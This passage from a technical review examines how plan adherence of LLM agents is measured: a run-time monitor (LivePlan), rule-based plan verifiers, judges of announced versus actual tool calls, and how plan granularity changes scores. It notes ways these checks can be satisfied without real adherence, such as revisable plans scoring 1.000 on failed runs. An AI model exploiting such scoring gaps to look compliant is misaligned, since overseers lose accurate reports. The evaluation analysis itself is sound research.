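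### LivePlan, a monitor that intervenes during the run

*Online Monitoring and Corrective Steering of Programming Agents* (Liu, Dehghan and colleagues, 2026) presents LivePlan, a system that uses the same kind of phase sequence and a graph of the agent's actions to monitor SWE-agent as it works. Before each proposed action runs, fixed rules check for ten kinds of trouble.

LivePlan blocks an action if the agent is about to patch before finding the bug, finish without a patch, submit without validation, or continue a loop of repeated thoughts or actions. For less serious problems, such as revisiting an earlier action or spending more than seven consecutive steps in one phase, it allows the action but adds advice to the agent's history. It blocks at most five actions in a row to avoid stalling the run.

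The advice is either a fixed message or a suggestion from a second, stronger language model, which LivePlan calls at most once every five steps. The researchers didn't have the second model decide whether anything is wrong, because a model asked to both diagnose a run and give advice has an incentive to find a problem.

They tested LivePlan on the Python problems in SWE-bench Pro and compared it with two simpler versions. One used the rules but gave only fixed messages. The other had no rules and asked the stronger model for advice every five steps. The table gives the share of problems solved:

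| Model running the agent | SWE-agent alone | Fixed messages | Advice every five steps | LivePlan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 21.8% | 25.0% | 28.8% | 34.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 13.2% | 18.9% | 26.1% | 28.4% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 52.5% | 54.2% | 54.5% | 58.0% |

LivePlan also raised plan compliance, mainly because agents skipped fewer phases and kept them in order. The rate of blocking problems in finished runs fell from 55.6% to 34.4% on SWE-bench Pro and from 40.3% to 13.7% on SWE-bench Verified. Phase fidelity sometimes fell. The researchers attribute this to useful advice from the second model, such as to run regression tests that the plan did not mention.

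Much of the gain in solved problems probably comes from the stronger model's knowledge of code. On problems where SWE-agent alone had the same outcome twice, fixed messages raised the success rate by 0 to 3.8 percentage points and LivePlan raised it by 3.4 to 9.9. Telling an agent that it has skipped a phase or got stuck seems to help a little, but specific advice about what to do next helps more.

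Detailed advice can also reduce an agent's success rate. In another system, SAGE, the stronger model reads a finished run and writes a new plan for a second attempt. SAGE lowered the success rate for two of the three models. In one run, the new plan directed the agent to a file that did not exist. The agent spent its first ten steps looking for the file and never produced a patch, although it had solved the same problem under the standard plan.

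MiniMax-M2.5, the strongest of the three models, rarely skipped phases. On SWE-bench Pro, LivePlan detected plan violations in only 1.9% of its runs, compared with 80.7% of runs with DeepSeek-V3. MiniMax-M2.5's most common problem was spending too long on navigation, which happened in 48.7% of its runs and would not lower any of the four compliance scores.

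## Matching declared plans to actions by rule

The phase scores in the previous section used a developer-written plan with four broad kinds of work. Oota and colleagues study plans that agents write for themselves, and they check every step. Their program passes a run only if the agent carried out every declared step in order. They also report a second measure, which scores some agents against a plan the agents can revise as they go. Scores on this measure are much higher.

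### Four benchmarks and a plan that nothing enforces

In the main condition, which Oota and colleagues call Plan+ReAct, a model writes a plan, receives it in its prompt, and then starts the usual ReAct loop of reasoning, action and observation. It can take at most 24 actions, and no software stops it from departing from the plan.

The household tasks come from *ALFWorld* (Shridhar, Yuan and colleagues, 2020), which turned a 3D home simulator into a text game with tasks such as putting a hot potato on the countertop. The agent types commands like "take mug 1 from countertop 2", and the game returns "Nothing happens" if a command fails. Oota and colleagues use the 134 test tasks set in rooms that do not appear in the training data.

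Oota and colleagues use tasks from two web benchmarks, 1,341 from Mind2Web and 204 of WebArena's 812. For *Mind2Web*, Deng, Gu and colleagues (2023) collected more than 2,000 tasks on 137 real websites, together with the actions that crowdworkers took to complete them. An agent can visit only the pages saved during that collection, and its score depends on matching the recorded actions. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *WebArena*, object that this scoring ignores other valid routes to the goal. They built working copies of a shop, a forum, a code-hosting site and a content management system, and they score agents on the outcome, such as whether the shop has received the order.

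The coding tasks are those of SWE-bench Verified, but with testing and package installation blocked.

Some of these restrictions could lower fidelity even if the agent tries to follow its plan. A sensible route through a website may be impossible on Mind2Web because nobody saved the pages along it, and a bug-fixing plan that ends with running the tests can't be completed.

The three models are DeepSeek-V4-Flash, Qwen3.6-35B and Gemma-4-26B. All have open weights and are fairly cheap to run. According to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the Flash model has 284 billion parameters, of which 13 billion are active at a time, and it performs worse than the larger DeepSeek-V4 model on difficult agent tasks. *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) describes the 26B model as equal to much larger open models in blind comparisons by people. None of the three is close to the best models now available, so the results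 provide little evidence about those.

### How the verifier works

Oota and colleagues call their program a verifier. It has four rules:

1. Remove any part of the plan that calls for no action.
2. Match each remaining step to actions with the same intent, such as "take", and the same target, such as a mug. The details differ between benchmarks.
3. Look for an assignment of steps to actions that keeps the declared order, and ignore any extra actions in between.
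4. Pass the run only if every scorable step has a match.

The third rule uses dynamic programming, much as lowest-cost alignment does in process mining. It applies no penalty for an unannounced call, but the match fails if even one planned step is skipped.

One of the traces in the paper is from a task to put two pillows on a sofa. The agent declared six steps:

| Declared step | Matching action |
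|---|---|
| 1. Look around and locate a pillow | Not scorable |
| 2. Go there and take the pillow | 3. Take pillow 1 from armchair 1 |
| 3. Go to the sofa and put the pillow on it | 7. Put pillow 1 on sofa 1 |
| 4. Look around and locate the second pillow | Not scorable |
| 5. Go there and take the second pillow | 10. Take pillow 2 from armchair 1 |
| 6. Go to the sofa and put the second pillow on it | 12. Move pillow 2 to sofa 1 |

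The paper prints the plan and the 12 actions, and the matches here come from applying the rules by hand. Steps 1 and 4 only require looking, so they aren't counted. The other four steps match actions 3, 7, 10 and 12, in the declared order, so the run passes. It would still pass if "go there and take the pillow" were split into two steps, because the necessary walks are also in the right places.

Action 4 shows why the order has to be part of the search. Straight after taking pillow 1, the agent also tried to take pillow 2. A program that paired each step with the first suitable action anywhere in the trace would match step 5 to action 4, find that this comes before action 7, and report a broken order. The verifier can pass over action 4 and use action 10 instead. (For a plain pass or fail, it would be enough to scan forward and take the first suitable action after the previous match. Dynamic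 programming is more useful for counting how many steps match in a run that fails.)

In the same trace, action 4 presumably failed, since the agent took pillow 2 again six actions later. Action 7 probably failed too, because the agent repeated it in action 8 with "move" instead of "put". The verifier doesn't detect such failures because it checks only that the agent attempted each step, so a run in which every command failed could pass. Oota and colleagues evaluate separately whether an action worked.

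Extra actions don't count against the agent either. If each planned step matches one action, only 4 of the 12 actions were in the plan, but the run still passes, as a run of four actions would. Whether the verifier detects a substituted step again depends on how narrowly it defines a match. Here, it depends on whether the target of "book by card" includes the card or only the flight. The travel booking from the first section fails either way because the agent skipped the refund check.

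### How often agents kept to their plans

Oota and colleagues summarise their results by saying that only 22% to 45% of runs on ALFWorld, Mind2Web and SWE-bench preserved the declared plan. They also break the results down by type of plan. Weighting those figures by the number of plans of each type gives approximate overall shares for each model:

| Benchmark | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Qwen3.6-35B | Gemma-4-26B |
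|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 28% | 24% | 24% |
| Mind2Web | 45% | 36% | 28% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 26% | 24% | 12% |

The exception is Gemma's overall result on SWE-bench, which is 12.1% in the paper's table. This is well below the range in the abstract, which evidently omits it. For WebArena, where plans averaged fewer than four steps, the text gives 65.6% to 69.1%, but the figures in the table differ. Neither discrepancy changes the conclusion that most plans on the other three benchmarks failed the check, but the table's figures are the better ones to quote.

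The verifier also excludes runs whose plans contain nothing it can score or match, which could greatly affect Gemma's result. The breakdown covers only about 77 of Gemma's 134 household runs. If the verifier excluded the other 57 or so for this reason, the true share of Gemma's runs that followed the plan could be anywhere from 14%, if none of the excluded runs did, to 56%, if all of them did.

If a plan lists alternatives, a rule that requires every declared step will fail an agent that sensibly stops after the first one that works. One agent, for example, planned two routes for heating a tomato and throwing it away, one starting at the fridge and the other at the countertop. DeepSeek's ALFWorld plans of this type averaged about 17 steps, and none passed. Oota and colleagues warn that these results aren't comparable with those for a single ordered plan. In the tomato run, however, the agent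 did depart from both routes, since the printed trace ends with it still at the microwave.

Agents' frequent departures from their plans may be partly due to chance. All three models ran at a temperature of 1.0, which leaves a good deal of randomness in each choice of action. *TAPE* (2026), which presents another system for keeping agents to a plan, calls this kind of departure "sampling error" and treats it separately from errors in the plan.

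Losing the plan from context is a less likely cause in runs this short. *Plans Don't Persist* (2026) reports that agents retain a plan only while its text stays in their context. The text probably stays there for a run of 24 actions, but an agent that works for hours and summarises its history may lose it. Fidelity could therefore be lower in long runs than in these.

### When two people read the same run

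To check the verifier, two people independently judged 100 household runs from Plan+ReAct. They agreed on 71, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.35. The verifier's kappa was 0.31 with one annotator and 0.34 with the other. Oota and colleagues point out that the verifier's agreement with the annotators was about as high as the annotators' agreement with each other.

This description is fair but only weakly supports the verifier. The annotators would have agreed on about 55 runs by chance alone. The two-pillow trace shows how they could differ. One might say that the agent abandoned its plan when it reached for the second pillow too early, while another might judge only what it eventually did.

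The published figures also allow a rough estimate of the verifier's accuracy on the clearer cases, the 71 runs where the two annotators agreed. On the other 29 runs, it necessarily agreed with exactly one of them. If its chance agreement with each annotator was between 50% and 55%, its kappa values imply that it agreed with both on 52 to 55 of the 71 clearer runs. It would then be wrong on about a quarter of them.

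An error rate that high can move the overall result a long way, depending on the direction of the errors. The formula for correcting a judge's count, from the section on Agent GPA, works here too. Take DeepSeek's 28% on ALFWorld:

| Runs wrongly passed | Runs wrongly failed | Implied true share |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 25% | 6% |
| 5% | 40% | 42% |

Both pairs of error rates are invented, but neither seems far-fetched. In both rows, most runs still depart from their plans, but the size of the problem differs by a factor of seven. Comparisons between models are also shaky, because the annotators' agreement varied from a kappa of 0.42 on Gemma's runs to 0.19 on Qwen's, although the Qwen figure is based on only 18 runs.

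Low human agreement limits every automatic score, including a language-model judge's. When people can't agree on whether a run followed its plan, there is no reliable set of answers to test the score against. Rewording the question can fix this, but a more sophisticated scoring method can't. A verdict on a whole run magnifies small disagreements, because one disputed step can decide it. If two annotators had a 93% chance of agreeing on each step, independently of the others, they would agree on every step of a five-step plan only about 70% of the time. OSWorld-Pro's annotators, who labelled single actions under detailed guidelines, agreed far more closely.

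People checked the verifier only on ALFWorld, where commands have a fixed form such as "take mug 1". Matching a plan to clicks or shell commands is probably harder, so there is even less reason to trust the exact percentages for the web and coding benchmarks.

### Why sequential planning scores 1.000

Oota and colleagues also built four executors, programs that run the plan themselves instead of leaving it in the prompt:

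- *Predefined* hands the model one step at a time from a fixed list.
- *Sequential* does the same, but a replanner can revise the remaining steps after each one.
- *Hierarchical* breaks the task into subgoals and passes the smallest pieces to separate workers.
- *Search* writes up to four different plans, runs each from a fresh start, and has a judge choose the best attempt.

They do not apply the verifier to these runs, because the executor's own records show that it issued the steps in the planned order. Instead they measure what they call adherence, the share of the plan's executable steps that the agent completed within its budget of actions. This is a form of coverage, and it gives partial credit. DeepSeek's results on ALFWorld were:

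| Executor | Steps planned | Steps completed | Adherence | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predefined | 5.9 | 5.2 | 0.871 | 55.6% |
| Sequential | 4.1 | 4.1 | 1.000 | 63.3% |
| Hierarchical | 13.1 | 10.4 | 0.812 | 84.0% |
| Search | 3.3 | 3.3 | 0.996 | 91.8% |

The sequential executor completed its entire plan in every run, with all three models, although DeepSeek failed more than a third of the tasks. This is possible because the run is scored against a list that the replanner can change. If a step turns out to be difficult or pointless, the replanner can delete it, and the score then covers only the steps that remain. On SWE-bench, the same executor again scored 1.000 with DeepSeek and Qwen, although they fixed only 40% and 24% of the bugs.

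The search executor's figure of 0.996 needs similar care because its unit is a whole candidate plan, and completing a plan means little more than that the executor ran it.

By contrast, the verifier compares each run with the plan as first written. When DeepSeek declared a sequential plan under Plan+ReAct, only 30.5% of its runs passed. A sequential plan is by definition one that the agent may revise as it learns more, so some of the failures could be revisions of the kind the agent had announced. The same model therefore has a fidelity of 30.5% or 100% for sequential plans on the same household tasks. The scoring rule doesn't account for the whole gap, because the executors also differ.

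An example shows what each rule misses. The task is to put a clean mug in the coffee machine, and the agent plans to go to the countertop, take the mug, go to the sink, clean the mug, go to the coffee machine and put the mug in. The countertop is empty, so the agent changes its plan. It now plans to fetch a mug from the cabinet and take it straight to the coffee machine, and it does exactly that.

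| Scored against | Result |
|---|---|
| Original plan | 3/6 |
| Latest plan, including the finished step | 5/5 |
| Both, with revisions counted | 3/6 and 5/5, with one revision: 2 steps dropped, 1 replaced, 1 added |

Scoring against the original plan catches the missing wash, but it also penalises the agent for looking in the cabinet, which was the right thing to do. Scoring against the latest plan penalises neither change and gives a perfect score to a run that failed. Only the last row shows that the agent dropped steps, and a list of those steps would show that one was "clean the mug". Agent GPA's judge has the same weakness as scoring against the latest plan.

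Reporting both scores takes almost no extra work if the software saves every version of the plan. It also makes it less misleading to compare, for example, the predefined executor's 0.871 with the sequential executor's 1.000, since only the predefined executor is scored against its first plan.

### Does enforcing the plan help?

On ALFWorld, DeepSeek solved 44% of tasks with no plan, 48% under Plan+ReAct, which doesn't enforce the plan, and 92% with the search executor, which does. Better plans don't explain the gap between the two planning methods, because a language-model judge rated the Plan+ReAct plans higher for quality, at an average of 2.84 out of 3, compared with 2.53 for the search plans.

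The success rate nearly doubled, but several other things changed along with fidelity to the plan, so fidelity may not explain the whole increase.

The search executor gets about three attempts at each task and keeps the one the judge prefers. To test how much the extra attempts help, Oota and colleagues run the plain agent three times with the same kind of judge, which raises its success rate from 44% to only 53%. Even counting a task as solved if any of the three attempts succeeds gives 60%. Repeated attempts therefore explain at most part of the gain, though the search executor also ensures that its attempts differ, which is an advantage of exploration.

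The 92% also comes from imposing search on every task, regardless of the plan type the model would have chosen. DeepSeek mostly declared sequential plans under Plan+ReAct. Success was 72% when each task went to the executor for its declared plan type.

The predefined executor gives the cleanest comparison because it runs one fixed plan once. With it, DeepSeek solved 56% of the ALFWorld tasks, compared with 48% under Plan+ReAct, and Qwen solved 55%, compared with 54%. Gemma improved far more, from 15% to 52%. But the executor also gives the model one step at a time under different instructions, which may help a weak model stay focused whatever the steps are.

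A more basic problem with attributing these results to fidelity is that the predefined, hierarchical and search executors all tell the model to ignore its current step or plan if the task needs something else. They describe it as a hint or as "a HINT, not a rigid script". The software enforces only the order in which it gives the model instructions, and the verifier was built to check whether the model's actions followed them. Adherence also doesn't track success across the executors. With DeepSeek, the hierarchical executor completed less of its plan than the sequential one but solved many more tasks.

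An experiment to isolate the effect of fidelity would have to fix the plan, the number of attempts and the number of model calls, and vary only how often the agent departs from the plan. A toy analysis in *TAPE* comes close. It takes a policy that solves Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, and injects planning errors and random departures. Success falls rapidly as the number of steps grows. However, random departures from a correct solution are nearly always harmful, while an agent may depart from its own plan for a good reason, such as noticing that the countertop is empty.

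## Checking each announced tool call against the call made

Agents often write a sentence such as "I will query the database" just before a tool call. That sentence is much easier to check than a whole plan, because the call it refers to is usually the next entry in the trace.

### Five labels for a turn

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Look the Same*, wrote a judge prompt for this comparison, although they were not studying plan adherence. They were looking for signs of distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs. A model trained this way may inherit the other's habits, including its mistakes. The judge first decides whether the agent stated an intention to call a tool, then chooses a label:

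| Label | What happened | Closest plan-level term |
|---|---|---|
| Consistent | The call matches the announcement, or there was neither | Matched step |
| Tool mismatch | The agent announced one tool and called another | Substituted step |
| Parameter mismatch | The agent called the right tool with different values from those announced | Substituted step, if the value determines the method |
| Omission | The agent announced a call and never made it | Skipped step |
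| Hallucinated action | The agent made a call without announcing it | Unannounced call |

Turns with no announcement and no call count as "consistent", so ordinary conversation would raise the share of consistent turns. If an agent announces a call in four of ten turns, fails to make the announced call in one of those four, and only talks in the other six, it is consistent in 9/10 of all turns but in only 3/4 of the turns with an announced call.

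The prompt has three rules to prevent false alarms. First, the judge records an omission only if the agent never makes the announced call during the turn, because an agent may write that it will look up an order, think about the returns policy in its next message and only then make the call. Second, when two thoughts precede two calls, the second thought may refer to the second call. Third, a call is not a hallucinated action if earlier conversation explains it, for example because the customer asked about a bill two turns ago.

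That last rule makes "hallucinated action" a much narrower category than "unannounced call". In the travel booking from the first section, the calendar reading is unannounced because no plan step mentions it. If the user had said earlier that Friday was busy, this judge would accept the calendar reading. The omission rule can be too strict, since a turn ends when the user next speaks. If an agent announces a refund check, asks the customer a question and does the check after the answer, the check counts as omitted.

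Yang and colleagues compared 18 models from eight companies with Claude Sonnet 4.5 in its thinking mode. They used 150 customer-service tasks from the benchmarks τ-bench and τ²-bench, 50 each for an airline, a shop and a phone company. The judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, read everything two models had written in one stage of a task, such as verifying the customer's identity, together with the nearby tool calls. It then labelled each model's pattern for the whole stage, rather than turn by turn, and scored their similarity from 1 to 5.

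Two models that make the same kind of mistake get a high score, because the prompt treats a shared anomaly as the strongest sign of distillation. A high score therefore doesn't show that either model did what it announced.

Yang and colleagues do not report how often each label occurred or any human check of the labels. People did check 50 judgments from a different task, deciding whether one tool's output supplied another's input, and found 96% correct. Two judge models gave the same similarity score in 46% of 50 comparisons and scores within one point of each other in 94%. The labels are useful definitions, but the study does not show how accurately a judge applies them or how often agents fail to make the calls they announce.

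### The right tool with the wrong argument

One of the phone company's tools, `refuel_data`, adds data to a line. It takes a customer number, a line number and an amount in gigabytes. Suppose the agent writes "I'll add 2 GB to your line" and then makes this call:

| | Announcement | Call | Same? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool | Add data | `refuel_data` | Yes |
| Customer | Not stated | C1001 | Can't tell |
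| Line | "Your line" | L1002 | Needs an earlier lookup |
| Amount | 2 GB | 5 | No |

A program that compares only tool names would report a match, and the customer would get 3 GB more than the agent announced.

Comparing arguments is harder because announcements rarely mention all of them. A check that flagged every unstated value would flag nearly every call, while one that ignored them would miss an agent adding data to someone else's line. A sensible check would compare stated values with the announcement and unstated values with earlier messages and tool results.

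The call in the trace may also differ from the one that ran. *Do Tool Calls Execute as Intended?* (2026) examines the software between the model and the tool, which can alter a call while packing or unpacking it. The alteration is silent if the result contains no error message. Evaluators should log the call both when the model writes it and when the tool receives it, so that they don't blame the model for a mismatch the software introduced.

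*Diagnosing with Insights* (Bi, Gao and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar judge in AgentScope, a system for finding the step that made a run fail. The judge receives the purpose of the previous step, the tool's name and its arguments, so it could catch the wrong amount. However, its prompt also has it assess whether the action advances the task, so an agent that announced a pointless search and then carried it out could fail despite doing exactly what it said.

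Finding the decisive step remains difficult. On 303 runs with deliberately inserted faults of ten kinds, AgentScope identified that step in 28% to 35% of cases, depending on the model it used. A judge that read the whole trace at once identified it in less than 4%.

### Reading the announcement correctly

A checker can also misread the announcement. In *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason*, Wang (2026) had language models play simulated poker and compared each model's stated decision with its move. One program extracted the decision from free text by looking for phrases such as "should raise". By this measure, Claude Haiku 4.5 contradicted itself 26.4% of the time and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite 22.0%. When the models wrote their decision on a labelled line, the rates fell to 0.7% and 1.8%.

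Most of the apparent inconsistency came from the program, which often picked an option the model had considered and rejected. A language-model judge would probably make fewer such mistakes than a phrase search. Still, if evaluators can change the agent's prompt, it seems safer to have the agent announce each call in a fixed format that includes the tool and its main arguments.

### Consistent turns and abandoned plans

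An agent can do exactly what it announces at every turn and still abandon its plan. Suppose the travel agent starts on its five-step plan from the first section but gets distracted by hotels:

| Announcement | Call | Turn label | Plan step done |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search flights | Search flights | Consistent | 1 |
| Look for hotels | Search hotels | Consistent | – |
| Compare hotel prices | Compare hotel prices | Consistent | – |
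| Book the cheapest hotel | Book the cheapest hotel | Consistent | – |
| Email the hotel details | Email the hotel details | Consistent | – |

All five turns pass, but coverage of the plan is 1/5. In another run, the agent is careless about its announcements but completes the plan:

| Announcement | Call | Turn label | Plan step done |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read the calendar | Search flights | Tool mismatch | 1 |
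| Compare Friday's prices | Compare Saturday's prices | Parameter mismatch | 2 |
| None | Open the refund policy | Consistent | 3 |
| Book by card | Book by card | Consistent | 4 |
| Email the itinerary to the user's work address | Email it to the home address | Parameter mismatch | 5 |

Only two turns pass, but coverage is 5/5. The third turn passes because the plan earlier in the conversation explains the call. The two parameter mismatches don't affect coverage because the plan didn't specify a day or an address, though the user might care about both.

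An announcement is in effect a one-step plan that the agent can rewrite before every call, so a high rate of consistent turns is easy to reach. Oota and colleagues' sequential executor scored 1.000 for much the same reason, since its plan could change after each step.

A model's move can match its announcement while both break the model's own rule, as happened in Wang's poker experiment. In one set of games, the models also wrote down the rule they were using, which was to raise if their estimated chance of winning exceeded the pot odds, a threshold based on the price of staying in the hand, by more than 0.05. In one hand, Haiku put its chance at 0.42 and the pot odds at 0.167, so its rule required a raise. It announced that it would only match the bet, an error that checking the announcement against the move can't detect.

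Haiku broke its own rule in this way in 218 of 1,928 decisions (11%), while its move contradicted its announcement in 0.7% of cases. In all but one of the 218, it chose a more cautious move than the rule required. In a further test, telling it to apply the rule mechanically roughly halved the problem. A poker rule isn't a multi-step plan, but a model could depart from a plan in the same way, by announcing the wrong next step and then carrying it out.

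### Judging a tool necessary and then calling it

*From Knowing to Acting* (Li, Yue and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a model calls the tools it judges necessary. In one prompt, the model sees a task and a list of tools and marks each tool as necessary or unnecessary, without using any. In a separate prompt, it gets the same task and can call the tools. The researchers compare both the judgments and the calls with the tools the task requires.

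The contrast is sharpest on 310 tasks that are impossible without tools. These are the results for two versions of Qwen3-235B, one that answers directly and one that reasons at length first:

| | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Right judgment, right calls | 53.23% | 92.16% |
| Right judgment, wrong calls | 43.87% | 4.31% |
| Wrong judgment, right calls | 1.29% | 2.35% |
| Wrong judgment, wrong calls | 1.61% | 1.18% |
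| Directional gap | +42.58 | +1.96 |

The directional gap is the second row minus the third, in percentage points. A positive gap means the model judged correctly and acted wrongly more often than the reverse. Li and colleagues conclude that reasoning mainly helps a model turn a correct judgment into a call. Reasoning also narrowed the gap in Claude Sonnet 4.5, from +10.00 to +3.87, but DeepSeek-R1, another reasoning model, had a gap of +44.51.

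The correct judgments may not show that the model knew which tools it needed, because marking every listed tool as necessary would nearly always be right on these tasks. On 398 other tasks that required no tools, the Qwen version without reasoning judged correctly only 8% of the time, so it may have tended to answer "necessary" regardless of the task. The improvement in its calls is clearer, as the share of tool-dependent tasks with the right calls rose from 55% without reasoning to 95% with it.

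Opposite errors also cancel in the gap, so the four shares are more informative than the gap alone. GPT-4o had a gap of 0 on tasks that need tools for only some of their parts, although both its judgment and its calls were wrong on 89% of them. Over all 1,076 tasks, the Qwen version without reasoning had a gap of −2.97, because its gap of +42.58 on tool-dependent tasks was offset by one of −37.18 on tasks that needed no tools. On those tasks, it often marked a tool as necessary and then correctly didn't call it.

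The model gives its judgment in a separate prompt, so it acts later without having announced what it will do. None of these figures therefore measures how often a model breaks an announcement, and the 43.87% is not an omission rate.

*Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use* (2026) estimates a model's judgment of whether a tool is necessary from its internal activity rather than from its answer. The two small models tested, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, again had the most difficulty turning that judgment into a decision about whether to call the tool. A habit of answering "necessary" is therefore less likely to be the whole explanation, at least for small models.

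### Reasoning-action mismatch in failed runs

Earlier, *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (2025) examined 1,642 traces from seven systems in which several language-model agents work together, using MAST, a classification of 14 kinds of failure. Reasoning-action mismatch, in which an agent's action contradicts its reasoning, made up 13.2% of the failures. Human annotators agreed closely on the categories (kappa 0.88), and the language model that labelled traces at scale reached 0.77.

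Sebin, Jha and colleagues (2026), in *IBM and UC Berkeley Diagnose Why Enterprise Agents Fail*, applied MAST to 310 runs of an agent that diagnosed faults in computer systems. They found the mismatch in 92% of Kimi-K2's failed runs. Those runs had 4.7 kinds of failure each on average, so the mismatch made up about 20% of Kimi-K2's failures (0.92/4.7). The 20% is the figure to compare with the 13.2%, which is also a share of failures.

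The category also covers more than cases where the agent announces one call and makes another. Sebin and colleagues include cases where the agent identified the right next step and then ran a redundant command. They list the mismatch as a fatal flaw in one part of their article and as recoverable in another.

Bi and colleagues point out that MAST labels a whole trace without marking the step where the failure happened. In *Understanding Software Engineering Agents*, Bouzenia and Pradel (2025) labelled individual steps. They checked by hand whether each action followed from the thought before it, across 2,822 rounds in 120 runs of three coding agents. Mismatches were rare but strongly associated with failure or higher cost. This suggests that a mismatch is a good reason to look more closely at a run. It doesn't prove that making an agent keep to its announcements would fix more bugs, because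 hard bugs might cause both the mismatches and the failures.

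## How the level of detail in a plan changes its score

The same actions can get quite different adherence scores depending on whether the agent's plan has three broad steps or fifteen small ones. A plan's granularity, or how finely it is divided, affects coverage, the announced share, pass-or-fail checks and the ratings of language-model judges, though not all in the same way.

### One run, five scores

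Suppose the travel agent searches for flights, compares prices, books by card and emails the itinerary, making two calls for each. It never checks the refund policy. Now keep those eight calls fixed and change only how the plan is written:

| Version of the plan | Steps done | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| The original five steps | 4 of 5 | 80% |
| Refund check split into four steps | 4 of 8 | 50% |
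| Each completed step split in two | 8 of 9 | 89% |
| Refund check merged with the price comparison, partial completion counts | 4 of 4 | 100% |
| The same merged plan, partial completion doesn't count | 3 of 4 | 75% |

The agent left out the same thing every time. In general, if it completed d steps and skipped k, and someone splits each completed step into a parts and each skipped step into b parts, then:

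coverage = da / (da + kb)

Whoever writes the plan affects how much each step counts by choosing how finely to split it. Splitting each of the four completed steps into ten would raise coverage from 4/5, or 80%, to 40/41, or 98%. Splitting only the uncompleted refund check into sixteen would lower it to 4/20, or 20%.

The score also depends on the rule for matching calls to steps. Coverage can reach 89% because the agent made two calls for each completed step, so each half has its own call. If the agent had made only one call for each completed step and each call could match only one step, the same rewriting would have lowered coverage to 4/9, or 44%.

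Scores from language-model judges also depend on the plan's level of detail. Under the Agent GPA rubric from Jia and colleagues, the agent could get a middle score for omitting the refund check, one of five steps. If the plan splits that check into four steps, the agent has omitted four of eight, and a judge could reasonably give it a 0. In their adaptation of this rubric, Oota and colleagues tell the judge to divide the plan into executable units before scoring it. The judge therefore sets the level of detail itself and might divide the same plan differently on another run.

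### Broad steps and unannounced calls

For unannounced calls, vague steps have a clear advantage. Suppose a coding agent makes ten calls to fix a bug in how a program compares dates. It mistypes a search and repeats it, opens the right file, reads three other files, makes a failed edit and a successful one, and runs a test twice because the first run times out. Compare two plans:

- Broad: investigate the code, fix the bug, test the fix.
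- Detailed: search for `parse_date`, open the file that defines it, correct the comparison, run the date tests.

| | Every call aimed at a step | One call per step |
|---|---|---|
| Broad plan | 10/10 | 3/10 |
| Detailed plan | 7/10 | 4/10 |

Coverage is complete in all four cases. "Investigate the code" would normally take more than one call, so a matcher will probably let that step match several, as in the first column. The detailed plan reads like a list of single actions, and a matcher that allows only one call per step counts every retry as unannounced. The broad plan would then probably score 10/10 and the detailed plan 4/10, even though the detailed plan gave the user much more information about what the agent was going to do. "Investigate the code" covers almost any call that reads a file, so the agent can hardly depart from it.

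### Why longer plans fail more often

Oota and colleagues' verifier fails a run if even one step is unmatched. If each step matches with probability 0.9, independently of the others, a plan of n steps passes with probability 0.9ⁿ, which is 73% for three steps, 59% for five and 48% for seven. An agent that writes longer plans can therefore get a lower faithfulness score than another agent that is equally reliable at each step.

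Splitting a step lowers the pass rate only if the parts can fail separately. The refund check above fails the run whether the plan lists it as one step or four. Detail lowers the pass rate when it adds requirements, such as a particular file or order, that the agent could miss while still completing the broader step.

The results for DeepSeek-V4-Flash on the web benchmark Mind2Web fall much faster than 0.9ⁿ. The last two columns below treat each group of plans as if all had the middle length, and the shortest group as if all had three steps:

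| Steps in the plan | Runs that passed | Expected at 0.9 per step | Rate per step that fits the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 3 | 73.3% | 73% | 0.90 |
| 4 to 5 | 39.2% | 62% | 0.81 |
| 6 to 7 | 31.2% | 50% | 0.84 |
| 8 to 10 | 10.0% | 39% | 0.77 |

On this rough calculation, length alone accounts for about half of the drop from 73.3% to 10.0%.

On WebArena, the same model's pass rate fell from 84.5% for the shortest plans to 45.0% for plans of 8 to 10 steps. Plan length alone could explain nearly all of this drop, since the results fit a nearly constant pass rate of 0.91 to 0.95 per step. On SWE-bench Verified, even the shortest plans passed only 33.4% of the time. The rate fell to 15.5% at 6 to 7 steps, a slower decline than a constant rate per step would produce. One possible reason is that many plans, short and long, include a step that agents seldom complete, such as running tests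 in an environment that blocks them.

### Harder tasks and different kinds of plan

Agents write longer plans for harder tasks, so the effects of plan length and difficulty are hard to separate. In the household benchmark ALFWorld, an expert needs 3.8 actions on average to examine an object under a lamp, and 8.7 to find two objects and put both away. A sensible plan for the second task is longer, and the agent also has more chances to get lost or reach its 24-action limit. On Mind2Web, Oota and colleagues found that success fell as tasks got longer for every method they tried, including the agent that wrote no plan.

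The type of plan changes with length as well. These are DeepSeek's Mind2Web results by the type it declared:

| Type of plan | Average steps | Runs that passed |
|---|---|---|
| Sequential (open to revision) | 4.1 | 56.6% |
| Predefined (fixed in advance) | 4.7 | 29.0% |
| Hierarchical (subgoals with smaller steps) | 9.8 | 14.5% |

Long plans are more often hierarchical than short ones, so the low pass rate at 8 to 10 steps may partly reflect how agents handle nested plans. Length can't explain the gap between predefined and sequential plans. If predefined plans had matched at the same rate per step as sequential ones, about 52% would have passed. Either something about predefined plans makes them harder to follow, or the model chose them for harder tasks. On SWE-bench the order is reversed, with 29.6% of predefined plans passing and 23.0% of sequential ones.

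The paper breaks the pass rates down by plan length and by type, but not by both together. Even a combined breakdown wouldn't control for task difficulty. A cleaner test would be to write a short and a long plan for the same task and score the same trace against both.

### Thirteen steps and 24 actions

The effect is largest when Oota and colleagues' hierarchical executor fixes software bugs. DeepSeek's results on SWE-bench Verified, with adherence as the share of planned steps completed, were:

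| Executor | Steps planned | Steps completed | Adherence | Bugs fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predefined | 4.79 | 1.41 | 0.297 | 37.2% |
| Hierarchical | 13.65 | 2.04 | 0.163 | 44.2% |

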